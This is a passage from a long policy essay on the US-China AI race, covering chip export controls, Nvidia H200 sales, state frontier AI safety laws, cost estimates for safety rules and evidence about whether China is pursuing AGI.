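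Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, held the second view and called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". That was premature, because by late 2026 AI was doing enough AI research for Anthropic to adopt a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

Even if AGI is far away, it is unclear how much power America would gain from China's dependence on American chips. America could threaten to stop selling them, but those already in China would keep working for years, and China would have more of them the longer America waited. But refusing to sell leaves America with little to threaten China with, and gives every Chinese developer a reason to help Huawei improve. Chhabra points out, however, that China had already been investing in its own chip industry for more than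 a decade. The controls strengthened that existing effort.

### Chip policy under Trump

Trump's policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier controls. It reversed the decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said America wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. Chhabra later told the Senate that the only addiction China's government would tolerate was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology.

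In testimony on 2 December 2025, Chhabra also urged the government not to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. Later that month, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case.

The theory that chip sales would keep China dependent was only one reason to allow them. The decision followed a meeting between Trump and Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Allowing the sales may also have helped Trump in trade negotiations. Chhabra complained of a bargain in which America would supply its best technology in return for Chinese licences for minerals and magnets.

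The government was also to receive 25 percent of the proceeds. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter ending in October 2026, so the government's share would have been about $600 million. That is a reasonable tax on an ordinary product, but it is very little compensation if the chips could help China win a race that decides who dominates the world.

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But China's government had not approved large-scale imports, so by November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. AsiaOne says the government wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology,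 though Chinese companies needed more computing power. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips that month without saying why.

China's refusal is strong evidence against the idea that chip sales would make it dependent, because its government saw that danger and acted to avoid it. The refusal is also some evidence against the claim that China is racing to AGI at any cost. A government that thought the next two years would decide everything would probably have taken the chips and worried about dependence later. Chinese companies wanted the chips badly enough to rent them abroad, and smugglers brought more into the country.

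The Trump administration restricted these routes in November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to use American chips legally without importing them, for example by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia. A new rule requires a licence to supply chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Exporters also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for many American-owned customers. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these five countries would pass chips on.

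The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the government to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and to protecting it from misuse. These aims conflict in the five countries. A Brazilian company that has to wait for an American licence may buy from Huawei instead, the outcome Sacks wanted to avoid.

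Congress wants to go further. Three bills would turn much of this policy into law, and in July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, summarises what each would do:

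- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the government require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and repairs of chip-making machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML, and give allies 150 days to adopt similar rules.

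A similar attempt failed in 2025, when lawmakers dropped the GAIN AI Act after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that America should always get the most advanced chips first. Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the act, asked why Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

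Scandal explains much of the timing in 2026. American prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, helped to smuggle chips to China, which the company denies. Huang had also had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials allege that she is a Chinese spy, but Huang said he had not believed she was. He resigned in November and returned within weeks. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, he admitted that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but said his company had obeyed the law (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

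Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, approved the three bills shortly before the hearing began. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed to add them to the defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed by 5 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) says anger at Huang and Nvidia pushed lawmakers to back the bills, which had been in preparation for months.

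Senators also supported the chip bills for different reasons. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Scott says that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that America must not lose. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants to "rein in unlimited development" of AI. She supports the bills to keep China's military from using American technology against America.

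### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by claiming that America is racing for "global dominance" in AI. It then says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. By this account, the winner is the country whose technology the most people use. This definition is close to Sacks's idea and does not include reaching AGI first.

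The export measures mostly depend on the opening claim. If China had no AI industry, the government would have little reason to do much of what the plan proposes for exports, apart from helping American companies sell more. The plan tells officials to help companies sell complete packages of American chips, models and applications to friendly countries, so that those countries don't turn to China. It also proposes stricter enforcement of chip controls, including ways to check where chips are, an idea that reappears in the Chip Security Act.

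The plan's promise of faster permits for data centres and power plants depends much less on the race. American companies would want electricity for their data centres whatever China did, and Trump had promised before he took office to cut environmental rules and expand energy production. Competition does add some urgency. Chhabra says that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the US, and that it keeps about twice the capacity it needs, while American regional grids usually have only about 15 percent to spare.

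Government agencies might also buy more AI, as the plan proposes, to save money or work faster, although the emphasis on the Pentagon has more to do with competition with China. Other measures have almost nothing to do with a race, including training for workers, help for courts in dealing with faked evidence, checks on orders for synthetic DNA that someone could use to make a dangerous virus, and a rule that the government should buy only AI free of "ideological bias". The section that discourages state AI laws does rely on the argument about a race, though the companies that wanted such a policy also had commercial reasons.

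The people who carried out the plan may have mattered as much as the argument. Krishnan came from Andreessen's investment firm, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been an executive at Scale AI. Transformer reports that Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. People with these backgrounds would probably have favoured faster building and lighter regulation anyway. The race gave them a reason that also appealed to members of Congress who cared a great deal about China and had little interest in the technology industry.

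Samm Sacks, a China specialist at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. One Chinese participant said its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

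## How the race argument is used against AI regulation

Opponents of AI regulation rely mostly on one premise of the race argument, that caution slows American developers and so makes them lose their lead. Since 2024 they have used it against a California safety bill, President Biden's executive order on AI, and state AI laws in general. The California bill failed and Trump revoked Biden's order, but Congress has not stopped states from regulating AI, and three have passed laws on frontier AI.

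### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. California's attorney general could have sued companies that didn't meet these requirements.

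Opponents said the bill would help China by driving developers out of California and discouraging them from releasing open-weight models. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that AI mattered so much to national security and American competitiveness that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Wiener replied that in its letter OpenAI did not criticise a single provision of the bill. He added that companies could not avoid the bill by leaving California, because it applied to anyone doing business there.

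Marc Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, lobbied hard against SB 1047, and Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic, which was at least as worried about China as those companies were, asked for changes and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, even though a small model used in a sensitive job might be more dangerous. He also pointed out that most of the world's leading AI companies were in the state. The veto is weak evidence that the China argument persuaded him, because a governor has good reason to worry about losing an industry to Texas whatever China does.

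### Biden's order and Vance's speech

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the federal government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. Three days later he signed a new order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended the decision a week later, just after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors. In a post that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes, he wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added, "Obviously not." He was wrong about China, which had been enforcing rules on generative AI for 17 months. He also exaggerated the order's effect, since writing a report on tests that a company has already run takes little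 time.

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance made the argument at an international AI summit in Paris. He said too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned European governments against working with authoritarian regimes, which he said had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance. In an argument that did not depend on China, he said that when a very large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or the company.

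The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed. The statement was not binding, so the refusal mattered mainly as a sign of American policy.

### The attempt to stop the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. That month Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (2025) that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported the ban. The Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Those 99 must have included nearly all of the Senate's harshest critics of China, so wanting to beat China was evidently not enough to make a senator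 support the ban.

Republicans tried again that November to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When this also failed, Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It begins by linking American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money.

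A president cannot repeal a state law, and only Congress or a court can override (preempt) one. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days of the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC repeated it in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

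Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to give people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure for change, but Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already postponed it.

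Congress has moved from considering a plain ban on state AI laws towards a trade in which companies would accept some federal rules in return for fewer state ones. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists what developers would have to do in exchange, including publishing information about their safety practices, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

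Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan has since moved towards Haworth's position, proposing in November that states be allowed to keep laws that protect people better than the federal one.

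In September 2026, after AI companies had warned about the dangers of their own models, House Speaker Mike Johnson used the China argument against federal action. He said a moratorium on AI development would mean that "we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). But Obernolte and Trahan's bill was not a moratorium. Johnson also said that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. If slowing down would give China the lead, a voluntary slowdown would do so too.

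By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a ban on state AI laws nor a federal safety law for frontier models. Democrats will control both chambers from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which makes a standalone ban less likely. Trump could still veto a bill he thought too strict.

### Leading the Future

After the Senate rejected the ten-year ban, supporters of the ban began spending on elections. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with about $100 million that favors light regulation and a single national rulebook. In its founding announcement, the network promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

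Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, each gave Leading the Future $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money is not used in elections.

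The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future, which had chosen Bores as an example, spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of regulation.

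By late October, the AI networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Committees linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Republicans did badly overall that year, so her defeat is weak evidence about AI. But Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

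### The laws that passed anyway

Wiener introduced a lighter bill, SB 53, in 2025, and Newsom signed it that September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, after getting changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

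| Law | What it requires of large frontier developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety plan, ability to shut models down, yearly audits, reasonable care to prevent disasters | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
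| SB 315 (Illinois) | Similar duties to the other two, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The opponents of SB 1047 won a delay of about a year and a weaker law, SB 53. The new law relies mainly on companies to disclose what they are doing, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's audits or shutdown requirement. Illinois has now adopted an audit requirement like the one in SB 1047.

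### When giving up rules would make sense

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, examines the claim that a country should put off regulating AI until it has won the race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it makes sense only if a temporary increase in speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more to a country's security than hurried development takes away.

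The first condition is probably too strict. Abiri argues that AI leads now last months, but Prasad and Welch's case for staying ahead needs only a temporary advantage. Abiri also grants that giving up rules might be rational if a one-year lead were decisive. Short leads make giving up rules less attractive, but they don't rule it out.

Abiri argues that models built without safeguards would help criminals and hostile governments with cyberattacks, propaganda and eventually biological weapons, and that companies racing to AGI might deploy systems they could not control. Some safety rules would also protect the American lead directly. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that SB 53 makes companies disclose how they guard unreleased model weights against theft. He adds that a small disaster could cause a panic and much harsher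 laws, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did for aviation.

Abiri tends to assume that the missing rules would have worked. A law that makes a company publish its safety plan may not stop the company from writing a bad one. How much security a country gives up by deregulating depends on how good its rules were.

### How much do rules slow developers?

Abiri argues that rules slow developers little, or even help them, and draws mostly on evidence from other industries. In Britain, financial start-ups that tested products under a regulator's supervision got sales approval 40 percent faster than usual. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress gave the agency more money and set deadlines for it. Abiri also credits California's rules on car emissions with helping to create Tesla.

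These cases show that good regulation is faster than bad regulation, but opponents of AI rules compare regulation with no regulation. A review of 9.9 months would be a great improvement for a drug company, but an AI company whose competitors are a few months behind could lose its lead in that time. Tesla gained because California's rules created demand for electric cars, and a duty to report accidents would not create demand for AI in the same way. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors said clear regulation was the main thing that would make their market grow, but that market was digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

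His better evidence is about Europe, which opponents of regulation often cite as a warning. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that European privacy law has costs, especially for small companies. But she attributes most of Europe's lag in technology to other causes, including fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and restrictive immigration policy.

Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety rules. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, had annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do similar work itself, since a large company pays higher salaries. He put the cost of training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, at $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

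People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for outside audits and chip-tracking technology, the demands he expected next. If, without these rules, America could train a model ten times as large as China's best, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large with them.

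Alexander also estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, a 2 percent rise in costs would set American developers back by three to six days.

The weakest part of this estimate is the assumed cost of training GPT-6. If a training run costs $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same $25 million of testing is 1 percent of the total, and the companies' tenfold allowance for delay and complexity brings it to 10 percent. By the same calculation, America would lose two to four weeks. This is probably too high for the largest companies, because the law adds only the cost of what they would not have done anyway, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already testing their models and publishing safety frameworks before any state required it.

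The duties themselves also seem light. A company can write its safety framework while it trains a model, and it files an incident report after something has gone wrong. None of the three state laws requires a company to get government permission before releasing a model. In New York, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. A fine that small adds little to the law's financial burden, but it might not do much to deter a company that wanted to break the law.

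Chip sales could affect the race much more than safety rules. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling China advanced chips could cut America's advantage in new compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. By his rule of thumb, America would lose at least eight months of its lead. David Sacks opposed safety rules because of China while defending chip sales. This was not simply hypocritical, since he argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology, but anyone who thinks a few days' delay endangers the country should worry far more about the chips.

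These estimates cover only light rules. If Congress required a six-month review before every release, or a pause in training, the delay could be as long as the American lead. The race argument is much stronger against such proposals than against SB 53. Alexander notes that most people who want a pause also want China to join it.

### Fifty states and smaller companies

The opponents' best argument is that a company may have to obey fifty state laws, even if each looks cheap by itself. States could define an "incident" differently, set different deadlines and require different audits. A large company can hire more lawyers, but a start-up has to pay for them with money it would otherwise spend on engineers. Trump argued in his December 2025 order that a patchwork of state laws is especially hard on start-ups.

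Banking provides evidence for this. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to restrain large banks. Abiri, who favours regulation, reports that it raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks said their compliance costs had gone up, and many stopped offering some kinds of mortgages and credit.

When states pass similar frontier safety laws, the costs of complying overlap. A company can run one set of tests and send the results to every state, and if it reports an incident within New York's 72 hours, it has also met California's 15-day deadline. If fifty states each passed a law that added a separate 1 percent to training costs, the total would be 50 percent. By Alexander's rule of thumb, that would set American developers back two to four months, which could be a large part of their lead. The costs would add up this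 way only if the laws contradicted each other, and so far the three frontier laws are much alike. Most of the 781 state bills Lehane counted never became law.

The frontier laws also exempt small companies. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model does not have to publish a safety framework.

Astral Codex Ten argues that laws about how people use AI could help China more than safety rules would, because China hopes to win the race by getting AI widely used. Under Colorado's original act, for example, schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI to make important decisions would have had to assess it for discrimination every year, tell the people affected and let them appeal. A small business might decide that using AI was not worth the legal risk.

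The patchwork argument is therefore fairly strong against fifty versions of Colorado's law and weak against the frontier laws. When opponents speak of "AI regulation" in general, they can use the burden of laws like Colorado's to argue against the frontier laws. The ten-year ban would have removed state laws without replacing them with a federal one. In contrast, Trahan's latest proposal could still leave companies facing many sets of rules if every state may keep a stricter law.

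### The rules Chinese companies face

China regulates its AI developers, though American politicians often talk as if they were unrestricted. Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must register its algorithm with the government, pass a security assessment and make sure the chatbot's answers are consistent with "core socialist values". In 2022, China had already begun to regulate the algorithms that recommend videos and news.

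These rules have delayed products. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had to hold back its chatbot Ernie for about six months while officials assessed it, according to work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that Abiri cites. The process later became faster, and Abiri says most of the leading models got through within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

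China has also softened its rules to help its companies. An early draft of the 2023 measures would have required a licence for every service and made companies guarantee that their models' output was true, which no developer could have done. Officials dropped both requirements. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The measures also apply only to services for the public, so a laboratory can train a powerful model and use it for its own research without following them.

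Chinese rules are mainly meant to control what people can read and say, so they are not evidence that China would copy an American law against helping terrorists make biological weapons. An American developer could reasonably complain that its Chinese competitors had no such duty. But a Chinese company needs the government's approval before offering a new chatbot to the public, which is a heavier burden on releases than anything in SB 53, RAISE or SB 315.

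## What China's government and companies are aiming for

The race argument assumes that China is trying to reach AGI before the United States does. China's government, army and many competing companies may want different things. The government's published plans are mostly about using AI throughout the economy, but several leading Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI.

Much of the argument that China is not racing to AGI relies on documents and interviews from 2024 to early 2026. Some of that evidence may be out of date, because by November 2026 Chinese laboratories were discussing recursive self-improvement and the Communist Party's theory journal had published a warning about an intelligence explosion.

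### What the government's plans call for

In August 2025 China's State Council issued the AI+ Initiative, which Transformer calls the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. The initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the 2015 Internet+ plan, it directs officials to spread a technology through one industry after another. Its best-known targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

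The plan's most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. A country with a shrinking workforce has good reason to automate its factories and hospitals, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which means AGI or something like it. This commitment is more cautious than the AI+ targets, since it has no deadline and does not favour any particular method.

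The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, also makes official documents hard to interpret. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may only mean a model that can do many kinds of task. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing its risks. That could have been an early decision to pursue AGI or a response to ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier.

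Other official writing suggests that Chinese leaders think of AI more like electricity than like nuclear weapons. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, compared AI in the *People's Daily* to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the party has long asked "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals" in five years' time. He thinks AI+ fits how the party's leaders imagined AI six years earlier.

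### The sceptics' case

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and co-author of *When the chips are down*, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the claim that the US and China are already racing towards a decisive strategic advantage is a fiction. He does call it "plausible" that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

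In a 2025 article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke wrote that China "is not presently racing towards AGI". They said most of its influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and saw current methods as promising but probably not enough to reach it. They also thought it unclear whether China's top leaders wanted AGI. After Chinese models began to match Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting wider use of AI, and the two writers saw no sign of a Manhattan Project for AGI.

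Training a frontier model takes a very large number of chips working on the same task, and export controls have left China short of them. A government that wanted AGI as fast as possible would probably take chips from many companies and give them to one or two laboratories. According to Transformer, China has made no concerted move to do this, which is some evidence that its government does not have that goal.

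China's government has not centralised compute. This is good evidence against a large state programme, but weaker evidence against a race. The American government has not centralised compute either, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are racing without its help. If Chinese companies wanted to reach AGI first, they could also compete separately.

Another argument is that less money is going into AI in China than in the United States. Transformer notes that Zhipu AI, one of the companies that say they are pursuing AGI, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the gap because Zhipu is much smaller than China's technology giants. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, less than a quarter of what the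 five large American companies counted by the International Energy Agency spent on average in 2025 (more than $80 billion each).

Chinese companies' low spending may reflect a shortage of advanced chips more than a lack of ambition. A company that can't buy enough of these chips has less reason to build huge data centres. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that a diffusion strategy suits China's advantages, including strong industry, plenty of data from particular sectors and many mid-level engineers. If the US lifted its export controls, Chinese companies might spend far more on frontier models, unless their government kept the chips out, as it has mostly done with Nvidia's H200.

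Kyle Chan, a China scholar who testified to Congress in 2026, says Chinese developers are "racing along other axes of progress: efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". Physical integration means putting AI into robots, cars and other machines. Chan attributes the developers' focus on these areas to both the limits on the industry and the government's priorities.

Some Chinese scientists also disagree with American companies about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that making language models larger will be enough. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, argue that AGI must have a body and learn by acting in the physical world. By their reasoning, work on robots is work on AGI, so an American analyst may count a Chinese robotics programme as diffusion when its director considers it the main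 route to AGI.

The sceptics are convincing about the government's written priorities, but China could still build AGI without making it a national goal. AI+ creates customers for better models, and companies will make their models more capable to win those customers. Many of the skills customers pay for, such as writing software and carrying out long tasks, are also useful for AI research. How soon Chinese companies reach AGI may therefore depend more on their chips and researchers than on whether officials have told them to build it.

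China's intentions matter more for whether the US could make a deal with it. A government that mainly wants productive factories would lose less by agreeing not to build superintelligence than one that hopes to use it to dominate the world. It might still refuse if it did not trust the US to comply or did not want foreign inspectors in its data centres.

### Companies that say they want AGI

The founders of several Chinese AI companies describe their goals much as American founders do. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in interviews in 2023 and 2024 that the company's aim was AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. In September 2025, Wu told Alibaba's annual cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and the final goal was superintelligence.

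By November 2026 some of these companies were also talking about AI that improves itself. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The sceptics' earlier work does least to address this part of the opposing case.

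These statements deserve the same suspicion as those of American executives. An ambitious goal attracts researchers and investors, and Zhipu has only announced an aim. The Tencent scientist's remark could also mean that Chinese researchers regard self-improving AI as ordinary engineering and are not thinking about dominating anyone. The LessWrong post offers the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, though Wu's speech is an exception.

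The companies also publish their models, which is hard to reconcile with a plan for world domination. Zhou (2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI development and governance, that Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu all released the full weights of their leading models in 2026. A company seeking a decisive advantage would presumably not give its best work to its rivals. Publishing makes sense for a company that is behind and wants customers and influence, but it can stop whenever it thinks a model is too valuable to share.

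Some of China's best companies are pursuing AGI, though they have less money than their American competitors and their government has mostly asked them for something else. It is therefore misleading to say simply that China is not trying to build AGI.

### State funds, the army and travel limits

Those who think China is in the race also point to the state's investment in AI. In January 2025 China set up a national AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. Two months later, officials announced a larger fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan, or $138 billion, over 20 years.

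The larger fund comes to only about $7 billion a year, less than 2 percent of what the five American companies spent in 2025, and it also covers fields such as quantum technology and hydrogen energy. But Chinese companies get much of their state help outside these funds, including cheap loans and support from local governments. The funds are evidence that China wants a strong AI industry, which few people dispute, but they are little evidence of whether it wants to build AGI first.

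China's army clearly wants AI. The government said in a 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and at the Communist Party's 2022 congress Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces. This supports the view that China and the United States are in a military contest, but most of the Chinese army's AI work, like the Pentagon's, does not need AGI.

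The government has also told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the US, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers would reveal secrets, or that the US would detain them to gain leverage over China. China believed the US had done this in 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer at America's request.

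The travel advice suggests that officials see AI as a strategic asset, which goes further than the comparison with electricity. The advice doesn't show that they are trying to build a superintelligence. A government might protect its experts in batteries or chip-making in the same way, because foreign competitors would profit from what those experts know.

China may also have a programme it has not announced. AI+ is public because thousands of officials and companies have to carry it out, so a secret military project would not appear in it. China kept its atomic bomb programme secret for years before the first test in 1964. A secret effort to build AGI would need very large numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best researchers, and American intelligence agencies would be looking for all of these. They reportedly found no sign of the "AGI Manhattan Project"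 that Sam Altman described in 2017, but that is not evidence of what China is doing nine years later.

The government could also change its mind, as Aschenbrenner expected it to. AI progress in 2026 has been fast enough to give China's leaders reason to reconsider. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were careful to write that China was not "presently" racing, and American officials should recheck that finding every few months.

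### How Beijing speaks of the race

Chinese officials usually describe the AI race as something the US started and is using against China. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. He also asked the US government to stop selling advanced chips to China and to prevent Chinese companies from using them abroad. China's commerce ministry responded that the essay was "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The phrase "Cold War" comes from the headline, not the ministry's quoted words.

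The state-owned newspaper *Global Times* found several Chinese experts who agreed. Xiang Ligang, who writes about telecoms policy, said Amodei proposed to hold China back even though he accepted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation. This is a fair description of Amodei's plan. Amodei can reply that a larger lead would give democracies more to bargain with. But the Chinese government has little reason to cooperate with a plan that requires it to fall further behind first.

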